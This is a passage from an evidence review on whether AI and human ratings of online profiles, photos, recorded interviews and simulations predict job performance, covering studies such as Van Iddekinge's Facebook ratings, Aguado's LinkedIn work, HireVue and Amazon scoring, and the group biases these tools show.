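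In *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion-Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2025) compared 80 pairs of honest and motivated samples and found average differences in validity of at least 0.05 for each of the Big Five traits. However, some of the motivated participants had been told to fake, and people told to fake do so more thoroughly than real applicants. Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025) also conclude in their review, *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, that the meta-analyses support a decline in validity.

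The way researchers measure the outcome can also inflate a correlation. Integrity tests, which ask about honesty and past misconduct, had an average correlation of 0.37 in one reading of a large 1993 meta-analysis. Schmitt objected that many of the studies also used self-reports to measure the outcome, so people who admitted to theft on the test admitted to it again in the outcome measure. In the seven studies that tested applicants and measured theft without self-reports, the average was 0.09.

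### Work-specific wording, observers and narrower traits

Researchers can improve on a standard personality questionnaire by asking how people behave at work instead of in general, since someone who keeps perfect files in the office may never tidy the kitchen. The table gives the averages from Sackett and colleagues.

| Trait | General wording | Work-specific wording |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.21 | 0.25 |
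| Emotional stability | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Extraversion | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Openness | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Scores based on LinkedIn profiles might have the same advantage, since the profiles are also about work, but this is untested. A model trained on a general questionnaire would still learn to predict general answers. The gain from work-specific wording might also be smaller among applicants. Watrin and colleagues counted 117 samples of employees and only three of applicants in the main meta-analysis on the subject, by Shaffer and Postlethwaite.

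In a 2011 meta-analysis, Oh, Wang and Mount found that personality ratings by observers such as co-workers predicted performance better than self-ratings did. This gives some support for replacing self-report questionnaires, but the observers had seen the person at work, and software that reads a profile has not. According to Watrin and colleagues, the analysis also included no applicant samples. Employers usually can't get co-workers' ratings of an applicant, except indirectly through references.

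Broad personality traits may be too coarse to predict job performance well. In *Revisiting the nature and strength of the personality–job performance relations*, Oh and colleagues (2025) studied 1,190 employees of a pharmaceutical company and compared ordinary regression with machine-learning models that can fit curves and combinations of traits. Conscientiousness was the most important trait, but its relation to performance was curved. According to Temple University's summary, performance rose with conscientiousness, but by less at extremely high levels. If the same is true of claims handlers, the difference between scores of 85 and 95 may matter less to the insurer than the difference between 35 and 45.

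Within conscientiousness, the narrower traits of order, deliberation and self-discipline mattered most. Straightforwardness and altruism were more important for selling to companies, and cheerfulness for selling to individuals, which supports Tett and Christiansen's argument for matching traits to jobs. The more flexible models predicted performance slightly but consistently better than regression when they used narrow traits, but no better when they used the five broad traits.

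*Measurement specificity with modern methods* (Speer, Christiansen and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for 1,043 police officers. The researchers predicted performance ratings from broad traits, narrower traits and answers to individual questions. An elastic net fitted to the individual answers predicted best. A hiring tool that condenses a long profile into five numbers discards that detail. Both studies used people who already had the job, so their models might predict less well for applicants.

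### From trait scores to performance

An AI score that correlates 0.25 with conscientiousness would correlate only 0.05 with job performance if conscientiousness were the only link between the score and performance. About 52 of every 100 people hired from the top half of such scores would be above-average performers, compared with 56 of every 100 hired from the top half on a conscientiousness questionnaire.

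The trait is unlikely to be the only connection, because a score with a correlation of 0.25 shares only about 6% of its variation with the questionnaire. The general formula, which allows for other connections, is

r = ab + p√((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here r is the correlation between score and performance, a is the correlation between score and trait, and b is the correlation between trait and performance. The last quantity, p, is the correlation between score and performance among people with the same level of the trait. With a at 0.25 and b at 0.20, this becomes roughly

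r = 0.05 + 0.95p

Since p can be anything from −1 to 1, the score's correlation with performance can in theory be almost anything from −0.90 to 1.00. Even a small p can affect this correlation more than the trait does. Suppose that among equally conscientious claims handlers, those with higher scores write better letters to customers, and p is 0.10. The score then correlates nearly 0.15 with performance, about three times the 0.05 that conscientiousness alone would produce. If the higher scorers instead spend work time polishing their profiles, and p is −0.10, the correlation falls just below zero.

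Closer agreement between the score and the questionnaire would narrow this range only slowly. If the trait correlates 0.20 with performance, the score has to correlate above 0.98 with the trait for the formula to guarantee that high scorers tend to perform better. Random error alone keeps most questionnaires for the same trait from agreeing that closely.

The insurer needs performance data to estimate p, and with those data it could correlate the scores with performance directly. Agreement with a personality test therefore can't replace testing whether the scores predict performance.

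## Direct tests of online profiles against job performance

A few researchers have compared assessments of people's online profiles with their job performance. In most of these studies, human judges rather than software assessed the profiles, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI scores, although a model trained on recruiters' ratings would learn to reproduce this kind of judgement.

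### Facebook profiles rated by people

Kluemper, Rosen and Mossholder (2012) published the best-known positive result. According to ERE, a news site for recruiters, trained evaluators rated the Big Five traits of 274 volunteers from their Facebook profiles, spending five to ten minutes on each. The volunteers also rated themselves. Six months later, the researchers collected performance evaluations from the volunteers' supervisors. The evaluators' ratings generally correlated more strongly with performance than the self-ratings did.

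*Researchers discover links between Facebook profiles, personality and job success* (Goodson, 2012) describes two studies of more than 500 students. But the researchers had job performance data for only 56 people, because the other volunteers had no job or no supervisor willing to take part. Among those 56, ratings of emotional stability and agreeableness correlated significantly with performance. *Social Media for Selection?* (Van Iddekinge, Lanivich and colleagues, 2016) points out that ratings of the other three traits, including conscientiousness, did not correlate significantly with performance.

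With 56 people, a correlation has to be about 0.26 or larger to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. A study this small can detect only fairly strong relationships, and it tends to overestimate their strength. Two significant results out of five would rarely happen by chance if the five ratings were independent. But if a general good impression influenced all five, the second result may add little evidence to the first. Kluemper and colleagues advised employers to be cautious until further research had shown that such ratings predict performance.

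Kluemper and Rosen, in *Future employment selection methods*, had earlier found that judges could typically tell high performers from low performers by their profiles. But the study used the profiles of only six people, far too few to support conclusions about applicants in general.

Van Iddekinge and colleagues came much closer to real hiring. They saved the Facebook profiles of 416 students who were about to graduate and look for work. Using these profiles, 86 recruiters with an average of 6.4 years' experience rated each student's general suitability and ten attributes, including adaptability, dependability, interpersonal skills and work ethic. Most employers would call these soft skills. About a year later, the researchers obtained supervisors' performance ratings for 142 of the graduates. The table shows how some of the measures correlated with overall performance.

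| Measure | Correlation with overall performance |
|---|---|
| Facebook rating: general suitability | −0.07 |
| Facebook rating: average of ten attributes | −0.12 |
| Facebook rating: work ethic, dependability, integrity and maturity | −0.18 |
| Questionnaire: conscientiousness | −0.02 |
| Questionnaire: extraversion | 0.22 |
| Questionnaire: self-efficacy (confidence in one's own ability) | 0.27 |
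| Self-reported college admission test score | 0.20 |

The suitability ratings and the ten-attribute averages did not predict any of the three performance measures, with correlations from −0.13 to −0.04. Graduates who looked more conscientious on Facebook got slightly worse ratings from their supervisors. That correlation was statistically significant, but it was one of several the researchers tested and may be due to chance.

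Three of the other measures did predict performance, so the null result probably doesn't mean that the supervisors' ratings were worthless. Together, the graduates' test scores, grades and questionnaires explained 15% of the variation in overall performance. Adding the Facebook ratings raised this to 17%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The Facebook ratings also had correlations of about zero with who left their job, but only about 4% of the graduates had left by then, so the study had little chance of detecting a relationship.

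Disagreement between recruiters may have hidden a weak relationship. When a second recruiter rated 90 of the graduates, the reliability of the suitability ratings was only 0.23. After correction for random error in the supervisors' ratings, the correlation between suitability and performance was −0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.09. If 0.23 is the reliability of one recruiter's rating, the attenuation formula raises the interval's upper limit to 0.09/√0.23, or about 0.19. A single recruiter's opinion of a Facebook profile was therefore close to useless for predicting performance, but the study can't rule out that perfectly consistent ratings would have had modest value.

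Recruiters also rated women's suitability 0.35 standard deviations higher than men's, and White graduates' suitability higher than Black and Hispanic graduates' by about the same amount. If the ratings follow bell curves, about 36% of Black applicants would clear a pass mark that half of White applicants cleared. This estimate is rough because the sample included just 29 Black and 45 Hispanic graduates.

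Van Iddekinge and colleagues examined the 36 profiles with the lowest suitability ratings. Nineteen contained profanity, 17 showed the person drinking or at parties, and 13 belonged to people whose names or photos suggested they weren't White. An employer would find these differences hard to justify because the ratings didn't predict performance, though they don't prove that the recruiters were prejudiced.

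One possible remedy is to make the recruiters more systematic, as employers do with structured interviews. *What's on job seekers' social media sites?* (Zhang, Van Iddekinge and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 60 new recruiters. Eighteen gave each profile a single overall rating without guidance. The other 42 took a 20-minute training, spent 15 minutes on each profile, made notes, and rated five qualities, such as integrity and stress tolerance, on scales with examples of low, moderate and high behaviour. The researchers averaged the ratings of two trained recruiters for each profile.

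The structured ratings correlated −0.06 with performance of core tasks and −0.22 with helpful behavior beyond those tasks, compared with 0.07 and −0.01 for the unstructured ratings. Structure also did little to make the ratings consistent. Even when averaged across two trained recruiters, they had a reliability of only 0.46, and a single general impression accounted for most of the variation in the five ratings.

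The study is weaker evidence than a second null result normally is, because its 81 participants all came from the earlier sample and it used the same performance data. Anything unusual about those graduates or their supervisors would affect both studies.

Another part of the same paper suggests that structure didn't help because the pages contained little job-related information for trained recruiters to find. Zhang and colleagues coded the public Facebook pages of 266 job seekers. Every page revealed the person's gender and race or ethnicity, 41% revealed religious beliefs and 51% contained profanity, but only 5% mentioned work-related training or skills.

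Content that looks damaging also doesn't necessarily indicate how someone behaves at work. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Becton and colleagues of 146 undergraduates, in which profanity and references to alcohol or drugs on Facebook were unrelated to the students' own reports of misconduct at work. Self-reports probably miss some misconduct, so this is only mild evidence that such posts are unrelated to it.

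### LinkedIn profiles and work outcomes

The commentary *Cybervetting* (2022) argues that LinkedIn profiles should be more informative than Facebook profiles because they are about work. It accepts that Facebook is of no use to employers, but argues that people behave differently with friends and at work, so the failure of Facebook ratings is weak evidence about LinkedIn. This fits the finding that personality questionnaires predict performance better when they ask about behaviour at work.

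The largest LinkedIn study with outcomes recorded by an employer is by Aguado and colleagues, who examined 615 employees of one Spanish technology company. The researchers coded 21 features of each profile, such as the number of contacts and the length of job descriptions, and compared them with the company's records. It was a concurrent study, since everyone already worked there. The company's records contained four kinds of outcome:

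- Productivity was the share of an employee's 1,880 contracted hours a year that the company could bill to clients or count as useful internal work.
- Absenteeism was the share of those hours that the employee missed without justification.
- Overall performance was a supervisor's annual assessment of the employee's contribution and competencies.
- Potential was the supervisor's estimate of how far the employee could develop in sales, people management and technical work.

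The profile features fell into four groups, which Aguado and colleagues call the LinkedIn "Big Four": breadth of professional experience, interaction on LinkedIn (also called social capital), interest in updating knowledge, and breadth of non-professional information. These groups describe how much people put on their profiles and how actively they use the site. They aren't personality traits, despite the name.

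Among the 502 junior employees, those with more interaction on LinkedIn had higher productivity (a correlation of 0.27) and less absenteeism (−0.17), after correction for random error in the LinkedIn measure. In a sample of this size, the correlation with productivity is very unlikely to be due to chance. But productivity was measured in billable hours, which depend heavily on whether a manager has assigned the employee to a client project. Billable hours also don't measure the quality of the work, so a programmer could bill many hours and write poor code. Working for clients also brings new contacts, so productivity may have led to a larger network rather than the reverse.

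Aguado and colleagues report no significant relationship between any of the four LinkedIn measures and the supervisors' overall assessment, which comes closest to what employers usually mean by performance. The assessment had a reliability of only 0.50, but a true correlation of 0.20 would still have appeared as about 0.14, which is easy to detect among 502 people. The results for potential are hard to use because the paper reports a correlation of −0.18 between breadth of experience and technical potential but describes the relationship as positive in the discussion.

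*Big Four LinkedIn Dimensions* (Andrés, Aguado and García-Izquierdo, 2023), by three of the same researchers, overstates these findings by saying that the four measures explain 50% of the variation in technology workers' job performance. The original figure, 55.2%, was the share of variation that the four groups captured in the LinkedIn features, not in job performance. A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7% of the variation in productivity.

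Andrés and colleagues also compared the four measures with 169 technology workers' answers to a soft-skills questionnaire. Workers with broader experience and more interaction on LinkedIn rated themselves higher on leadership, communication and teamwork, among other skills. The researchers did not measure performance, so the study shows only that LinkedIn use may be related to how people rate their own soft skills.

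Other LinkedIn studies used outcomes less directly tied to job performance. In Roulin and Levashina's *LinkedIn as a new selection method* (2018), assessors, mostly untrained students, judged profiles and made hiring recommendations. *Cybervetting* reports that people with better recommendations were more likely to get a promotion or a job that matched their degree. They may have gotten those jobs only because recruiters liked the same things about them as the assessors did. A promotion is better evidence of performance because the employer has seen the person work, but it also depends on vacancies, ambition and office politics.

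Fernandez and colleagues (2021) found LinkedIn features that were related to personality, such as the number of connections for extraversion and reported grades for conscientiousness. They studied which signs of personality a profile contains, so their results don't show whether those features predict job performance.

Two commentaries from 2022 disagree about a study of sales employees by Cubrich and colleagues (2021). According to *Cybervetting*, employees whose profiles had a summary section and their company's logo as a background picture did better on two measures of sales. Mönke and Schäpers (2022), in *Too early to call*, list the same study among those that found essentially no correlation with job performance. Both descriptions could be fair if only a few of the features tested were related to sales. Cubrich and colleagues hadn't predicted which features should matter, so some of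 the positive results may be coincidences. The logo would also be hard to use in hiring, because applicants are unlikely to display the logo of a company they haven't joined.

### Software scores and insurance agents

Far fewer studies have tested software-generated scores against job performance. *Cybervetting* noted in 2022 that no research had examined automatic personality assessment on professional networking sites. Roulin and Stronach studied automated ratings of LinkedIn profiles the same year. Sajjadiani and colleagues (2019) used machine learning to predict performance and turnover, but from applicants' work histories rather than personality or soft-skill scores.

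*Decision Traces* (Shafiq, 2026) reports a larger and more direct test. Shafiq runs AI Synapse, which sells scoring software under the name NODES. The software scores people on teamwork, leadership, adaptability, communication, problem-solving and resilience, and combines these into an overall score from 0 to 100. An American insurance company used it while hiring sales agents. The data cover 10,765 agents hired from 2022 to 2025, and the outcome was an objective measure of performance, whether an agent reached a sales target set by the insurer.

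Shafiq does not specify what material the software scored. The software scored almost 99% of the agents, including thousands hired before the company began using it, so it presumably worked from stored application records rather than a new test. If so, the study tests AI soft-skill scores based on application material, not on LinkedIn or social media profiles.

The paper measures prediction with AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen agent who reached the target scored higher than a randomly chosen agent who missed it. An AUC of 0.50 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results for agents hired before 2025, whose scores could not have influenced the decision to hire them.

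| Information used | Agents | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AI score | 7,055 | 0.518 |
| Six separate soft-skill scores | 7,055 | 0.550 |
| Résumé keywords and where the agent was recruited | 7,055 | 0.558 |
| All of the above | 7,055 | 0.575 |
| Personality type from a questionnaire | 229 | 0.647 |

The overall AI score was barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.518. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.03 if scores follow a bell curve. The true figure could be lower, because the developers may have trained the model on some of the same agents' results.

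The score was somewhat more predictive among 714 agents hired in 2025, when managers could see it before hiring. Its AUC was 0.57, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10. Shafiq calls this a lower bound because managers tended not to hire low scorers, which restricts the range of scores. But managers who had seen the scores could also have given high scorers more support or better sales leads, which would make the score look more predictive than it was.

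Among agents who scored in the lowest fifth, 16% reached the target, compared with 31% in the middle fifth, and the rate was no higher among those who scored above that. The score might therefore help the company avoid some weak prospects, but wouldn't help it choose between average and high scorers.

Shafiq argues that predicting who will succeed is the wrong test. Among agents who reached the target, reaching it a day sooner was associated with $114 more in annual premiums for high scorers, compared with $41 for low scorers. The high-scoring group had 71 agents, and Shafiq describes the pattern as suggestive. Even if the pattern held up, it would have limited use in hiring, because an employer doesn't know in advance which applicants will reach the target or how quickly.

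The personality questionnaire did much better than the AI score, with an AUC equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2. The comparison is uncertain because only 229 agents had usable results, and they worked where managers had chosen to use the questionnaire. Still, the company has no reason, based on these results, to replace the questionnaire with the AI score.

Résumé keywords also predicted performance poorly. Shafiq tested 3,597 skills listed in the agents' application profiles. After a strict correction for the number of tests, none predicted reaching the target, and 30 predicted missing it. Of the agents with insurance experience, 28.0% reached the target, compared with 33.7% of those without it. This may partly reflect how the company hired. If managers hired people without experience only when they had other strengths, experience would look like a disadvantage among those hired, even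 if it helped among applicants in general. This can't fully explain the gap, because about four-fifths of the agents had no insurance experience.

### Personality inferred from photos

The largest study of personality inferred from online profiles is *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2026). It used software to estimate the Big Five traits from photos of 96,000 MBA graduates and linked the estimates to LinkedIn data. These "Photo Big 5" estimates predicted the rank of the graduates' business schools, their pay, their moves between jobs and their career advancement. The estimates were only weakly related to test scores.

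Knowledge at Wharton's *Can your face predict your salary?* describes several ways faces and personality might be connected. Genes and hormones can affect both. People may also develop traits in response to how others treat them, or show their personality in how they pose.

But a face could predict pay without revealing anything about personality or performance. Recruiters and managers may favour people who look confident or friendly. Those people would then get better jobs and higher pay even if they did no better work, and software that detected the same facial features would predict their pay. Guenzel and colleagues report that the photo scores predict outcomes about as well as race does. Few people would treat a link between race and pay as a reason to hire by race, and the same caution applies to scores based on faces.

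The graduates also worked in different occupations. The researchers find that people tend to enter occupations where their traits are valued, and earn more when their traits match the job. The photo scores may therefore predict pay partly by predicting occupation, which doesn't help an employer choose between applicants for the same job. Guenzel and colleagues present the scores as a research tool and warn that using them in screening raises concerns about discrimination and personal autonomy.

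*LinkedIn Profile Characteristics and Professional Success Indicators* (2025) likewise concerns career success.

### Whether it is too early to judge

In *Is cybervetting valuable?* (2022), Wilcox, Damarin and McDonald doubt that employers gain much by looking applicants up online. Mönke and Schäpers reply that the evidence is too contradictory for a verdict. They contrast the null results with Kluemper's positive results on Facebook and the LinkedIn studies by Aguado and by Roulin and Levashina. Agreement between raters also varied, from good in some studies to very little in others.

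Mönke and Schäpers suggest that whether online profiles predict job performance may depend on the website, the job, the recruiter and the trait. Recruiters may judge visible qualities such as extraversion and communication reasonably well but fail on less visible ones. Mönke and Schäpers also think it unfair to expect ratings based on profiles to do much better than questionnaires, since broad personality traits predict performance only weakly even when people fill in a questionnaire.

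The null results don't settle the question for all online data. The two Facebook studies share a sample of graduates from one American university. Recruiters judged those graduates for a range of jobs rather than the job each one ended up in, which could have weakened any relationship with job performance. LinkedIn profiles contain far more about work than Facebook profiles do, and software can be more consistent than recruiters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that machine learning might be more fruitful than human ratings.

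The evidence is more negative than a count of positive and negative studies suggests. Van Iddekinge and colleagues scored applicants before they were hired, measured their performance later, and found no useful relationship between the two. Their study deserves more weight than any of the positive ones. Its sample was two and a half times as large as Kluemper's, which had performance data for 56 people. Roulin and Levashina measured jobs and promotions rather than performance. Aguado and colleagues used measures that weren't personality scores and had no significant relationship with supervisors' overall assessments.

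Better software might not have changed that result. The graduates' self-reported conscientiousness correlated at −0.02 with performance in this sample, so software that reproduced their questionnaire scores perfectly would not have predicted performance either. Measuring extraversion or self-efficacy, which did predict performance, could have helped, but only if the software measured them accurately. Scores that correlated at 0.30 with extraversion, and were otherwise unrelated to performance, would have correlated at only about 0.07 with performance.

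The argument for waiting supports doing more research, but not using the scores in the meantime. It would be a mistake to conclude that online data can never predict performance, but an employer that rejects applicants on a score needs some reason to think they would have done worse. A lack of conclusive evidence against the score isn't such a reason. Mönke and Schäpers also wrote in 2022, before Shafiq's results, which come from one company and one product but cover thousands of agents and an objective measure of sales. In those results, the overall score predicted almost nothing among the agents hired without it.

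## What scored interviews, chatbots and simulations have shown

A LinkedIn profile contains only what the person chose to post. In a recorded interview, every applicant for a job answers the same questions, and the employer can choose questions about the job. If an insurer asks all its applicants to describe a time they dealt with an angry customer, it can learn something from a vague answer, but not from a profile that never mentions angry customers, because the person wasn't asked about them.

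In Sackett and colleagues' revised estimates, structured interviews by human interviewers predicted performance about twice as well as unstructured ones. Some products now replace the human scorer with software. Others use simulations, in which applicants handle invented problems from the job, or chatbots that ask everyone the same questions. Several studies have compared scores from such tools with outcomes at work, but most of these studies come from companies that sell or use the tools.

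### HireVue's interview scores at five employers

HireVue sells software that records and scores video interviews. The fullest test of its scores is *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue, and the fifth worked at Utah State University.

The software scores 15 competencies, including adaptability, composure, dependability and problem solving. The researchers built it from answers that real applicants recorded for a wide range of mostly entry-level jobs in the United States. They kept a question only if two psychologists agreed that it was well structured and would draw out the competency. Most competencies had between 1,400 and 2,800 answers. Communication had almost 30,000, because raters scored it in every answer.

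The labels came from 30 raters the researchers hired and trained to use a five-point scale with descriptions of weak, middling and strong answers. At least two raters scored each answer independently. The averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.66.

The software uses only a transcript of the applicant's answers. The researchers left out voice and facial expressions, partly because some facial software is less accurate for people with darker skin. They used ridge regression to predict the raters' average score from which words appeared in each answer and an embedding of 768 numbers. A second penalty in the regression discourages differences in average scores between men and women, age groups and ethnic groups.

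The software's scores correlated 0.66 on average with the raters' scores, ranging from 0.55 to 0.74 across competencies. The reliability of the ratings was coincidentally also 0.66, so random error in them limits the possible correlation to about √0.66, or 0.81. The software therefore reproduced the raters' judgements well. The average correlation may be slightly inflated, because although the researchers compared candidate models on held-out answers, they describe training and validating the final models on the whole dataset.

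Some applicants interviewed again for the same job or a different one, about six weeks later on average. Their two sets of scores correlated 0.72, which is a measure of reliability. This is a harder test than rescoring an unchanged profile, because applicants gave new answers and could choose different examples. Still, 0.72 is well below the 0.90 minimum for decisions about individuals.

The 15 scores also overlap, despite their separate names. Across 34 organisations, scores for different competencies correlated 0.58 on average. Communication scores overlapped the most, correlating 0.74 on average with scores for the other competencies, which is higher than their correlation with the raters' own communication scores. Liff and colleagues suggest that the models overlap because they use many of the same words. Employers should therefore give little weight to a small difference between, for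 example, an applicant's composure and dependability scores. The overlap matters less when employers use the average of the scores, as the researchers did when they compared the scores with performance.

They did this at five employers, choosing the competencies for each job after analysing the work.

| Job | Type of study | Measure of performance | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance sales, call centre | Predictive | Revenue relative to marketing costs | 228 | 0.27 |
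| Sports retailer, call centre | Predictive | Supervisor evaluations, adherence to standards and customer ratings | 165 | 0.23 |
| Insurance customer service, call centre | Concurrent | Customer ratings | 259 | 0.26 |
| Factory maintenance | Predictive | Supervisor rating | 292 | 0.20 |
| Insurance customer service, call centre | Predictive | Supervisor rating | 180 | 0.23 |

The average correlation, weighted by sample size, is 0.24. If the true correlation is the same at all five employers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.29. If an employer hired from the top half of such scores, about 58 of every 100 hires would be above-average performers.

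This evidence is much better than any published for scores from online profiles. Four of the five studies scored people before they were hired, and the outcomes include revenue and customers' opinions as well as supervisors' ratings. Two of the jobs are in insurance customer service and are similar to the claims handler's.

The true correlation among applicants may be higher than 0.24. Employers were using the software to hire, so some low scorers probably never got the job. The researchers didn't correct for any resulting range restriction or for random error in the performance measures, because they didn't know enough about how each employer had combined the scores with other information.

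The 0.24 estimate may also be too high. Even if the true correlation were the same at all five employers, samples of this size would produce correlations this close together only about 7% of the time. That may be luck, but Liff and colleagues do not explain how they chose these five employers from HireVue's customers, and they did not register their analysis in advance. Less favourable results could exist at other employers.

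The researchers compare their average with 0.32, the uncorrected average for structured interviews scored by people. That figure comes from other employers and other jobs, and nobody rated the interviews in these five samples by hand, so the software's slightly lower average doesn't show that it is worse than a human interviewer. Trained raters might have predicted performance better than the software did from the same answers, or no better.

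The results also don't support the claim that the scores work "across a wide variety of jobs and industries". Four of the five jobs were in call centres, where employees spend the day talking to customers, so a score based on how well someone answers questions aloud is obviously relevant to the work. The correlation was lowest for maintenance workers, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

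Applicants' behaviour may also have changed. Liff and colleagues presented parts of the research in spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so at least some of the interviewees couldn't have asked a chatbot to draft their answers.

### Amazon's recorded simulation

Liu, McNeney and five co-authors, all of whom worked for Amazon, collected human ratings, which HireVue's five samples lack. For *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, they invited 9,940 interns and recent graduates at a large technology company to try a simulation of a day at work, and 3,174 took part. Participants dealt with colleagues in five connected scenarios and recorded a spoken reply to each, averaging 43 seconds.

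Forty psychologists listened to the recordings and scored decision-making and six interpersonal skills, such as active listening and social influence. The researchers trained a language model to predict the psychologists' average scores from transcripts. The model's scores correlated with those averages at 0.66 to 0.74 for people who weren't in the training data.

The paper reports a reliability of 0.91 to 0.94 for those averages, which seems too high. A single psychologist's scores had a reliability of only 0.21 to 0.29. The formula for averaging repeated scores turns those figures into 0.91 to 0.94 with 40 scorers per recording, but no recording had more than six. With five or six, it gives about 0.57 to 0.71. The psychologists disagreed a good deal, and the software came about as close to their averages as that disagreement allowed.

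The researchers compared both sets of scores with managers' ratings of 290 employees whose data had not been used to train the model. The psychologists' overall score correlated 0.13 with overall job performance, and the software's correlated 0.12. For interpersonal and decision-making performance, which is closer to what the simulation was built to measure, the correlations were 0.14 for the psychologists and 0.15 for the software. Software could replace the psychologists here with no visible loss of accuracy, but both sets of scores predicted performance only weakly.

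The software's scores for individual skills correlated between 0.08 and 0.21 with the managers' ratings. Oral communication had the highest correlations, at 0.17 for overall performance and 0.21 for the narrower measure. The overall score's correlation was 0.12, but with 290 people, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.23.

Liu and colleagues consider these figures too low, because the company had already selected these employees with tests and structured interviews. Correcting for that range restriction and for random error in the managers' ratings raises the overall score's correlation with job performance to 0.23. Some correction is reasonable for such a selected group, but nearly half of the corrected figure comes from assumptions about applicants and managers rather than from the data. The study was also concurrent, using volunteers whose jobs didn't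 depend on the result, and real applicants might have prepared more or exaggerated more.

The researchers also tested incremental validity, which few studies in this field do. In the job with the most participants, the company's existing assessments explained 2.4% of the variation in performance, and adding the simulation raised this to 5.2%. The gain is encouraging for a test that takes a few minutes, but it is based on 135 people and only just reaches statistical significance. The comparison also favours the simulation because the company had hired these people partly on the existing assessments, and the resulting range restriction makes those assessments look weaker than they would among applicants.

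The software may partly measure fluency in English. Asian employees who had spent most of their lives in non-English-speaking countries scored 0.68 standard deviations below White employees on average, while other Asian employees scored 0.20 below. The psychologists' scores had a similar gap, so the software seems to have learned most of the gap from them. Transcription errors may have widened it, since the error rate was 21% for Chinese accents and 18% for Indian accents, compared with 11% for American ones. The researchers found no sign that the scores predicted performance differently for different groups, but they calculated that they had less than a 50% chance of detecting a small difference.

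### A leadership simulation with much higher figures

Employers often use assessment centres to choose managers. Candidates do exercises that imitate a manager's work, and trained assessors rate them. Bronkhorst and Becker, in *Use of artificial intelligence in leadership competency development and selection* (2026), tested whether software could rate the written answers from such exercises. They report that the software's ratings had correlations of 0.63 to 0.73 with human assessors' ratings and criterion-related validities of 0.51 to 0.54.

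If the second pair of figures were accurate, the software would predict better than any conventional method in Sackett and colleagues' table, including structured interviews at 0.42. Its validity would also be at least twice HireVue's average.

The software had far more material than a typical interview provides. *Can an algorithm judge a future leader?* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers started with answers from 15,411 applicants for leadership roles at 283 companies. Each applicant had written about 2,200 words on roughly 20 business problems. A program sorted the 33 million words into 38 themes, which psychologists reviewed and named as competencies, such as strategic thinking. Experts then labelled examples to train the software to recognise each competency in new answers.

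The high validity figures warrant caution. One sample with a real-world outcome consisted of 80 leaders at a manufacturing company. In a sample that small, an observed correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value from about 0.33 to 0.66. Bronkhorst also works for Evalex Talent Solutions, an assessment firm.

A more important issue is the outcome, which Dolan describes as career progression, not rated job performance. Experienced managers have had more practice with the kind of business problems used in the exercise. If the researchers compared the scores with how far people had already risen, a high correlation could reflect that practice. In that case, the scores would be little help in choosing between two candidates at the same level.

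The study's accuracy and recall figures of 0.91 describe how well the software recognised the competencies that experts had labelled in the text, not what share of good leaders it identified.

### Personality scores from interviews

All three of those studies scored competencies. The evidence is much weaker for products that estimate personality traits from interviews, because researchers have mostly compared their scores with other personality ratings.

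The most detailed of these comparisons is the mock-interview experiment by Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*. They recorded 1,073 students and online workers in three groups and had observers rate each participant's Big Five traits from the recordings. They trained one set of models on these ratings and another on the participants' own questionnaire answers. Unlike HireVue's software, the models used voice and facial movements as well as words. The table gives averages across groups.

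| | Trained on observers' ratings | Trained on self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the label, same group | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Correlation with the label, other groups | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Conscientiousness only, same group | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Correlation between two interviews | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Models trained on observers' ratings were much more accurate than models trained on self-reports, and they kept most of their accuracy with people who had answered different questions. They did best on extraversion, with a correlation of about 0.65. The models trained on self-reports had almost no accuracy when applied to another group.

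However, the observers' ratings of conscientiousness correlated only 0.09 with the participants' ratings of themselves. A model that correlates 0.42 with the observers' ratings would correlate about 0.04 with the self-ratings if the observers' ratings were the only link between the two. The observers may have been more accurate than the participants, but the experiment had no record of the participants' behavior at work to check this against.

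Hickman and colleagues also provide an example of a score that is consistent but doesn't measure the trait it is meant to. The models trained on self-reported emotional stability gave people similar scores in two different interviews, with a correlation of 0.76. In new groups, however, those scores correlated only about 0.10 with self-reports. The scores evidently reflected some other stable feature of how people talk or look on camera.

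Scores also depended on which group a model was trained on. Models trained on different groups scored the same 99 people, one using the first interview and the other using the second. Their scores correlated at 0.66 for extraversion but 0.05 for emotional stability, even though both models had learned from observers. Two vendors could therefore sell almost unrelated scores under the same name.

The experiment measured only academic outcomes, and the scores predicted some of them poorly. In the larger student group, scores from models trained on observers' ratings explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in college grades, which was not statistically significant. Higher agreeableness scores correlated with lower mathematics results (−0.22 and −0.24).

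Language models can also rate interview transcripts without training on labelled cases. *Can large language models assess personality from asynchronous video interviews?* (Zhang, Koutsoumpis and Oostrom, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simulated interviews with 685 people. The two models matched or beat purpose-built models on some traits, including extraversion, but not on conscientiousness. Their ratings were also unreliable and possibly biased, and the researchers advise caution about using them for employment decisions. The study compared the ratings with human ratings and other software, but not with job performance.

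A newer study suggests that a shared task isn't enough on its own to make AI ratings closely match people's test scores. *From Tasks to Traits* (2026) used recordings of 363 people in short online group discussions like those in assessment centres. Software transcribed the discussions and separated the speakers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated each person's Big Five traits, narcissism and intelligence. Averaging several runs produced reliabilities of 0.75 to 0.92. Correlations with the participants' own test scores were much lower, at 0.20 for openness and intelligence, 0.12 to 0.16 for extraversion, agreeableness and narcissism, and 0.07 to 0.11 for emotional stability and conscientiousness. Conscientiousness was the only trait on which the ratings were no better than chance.

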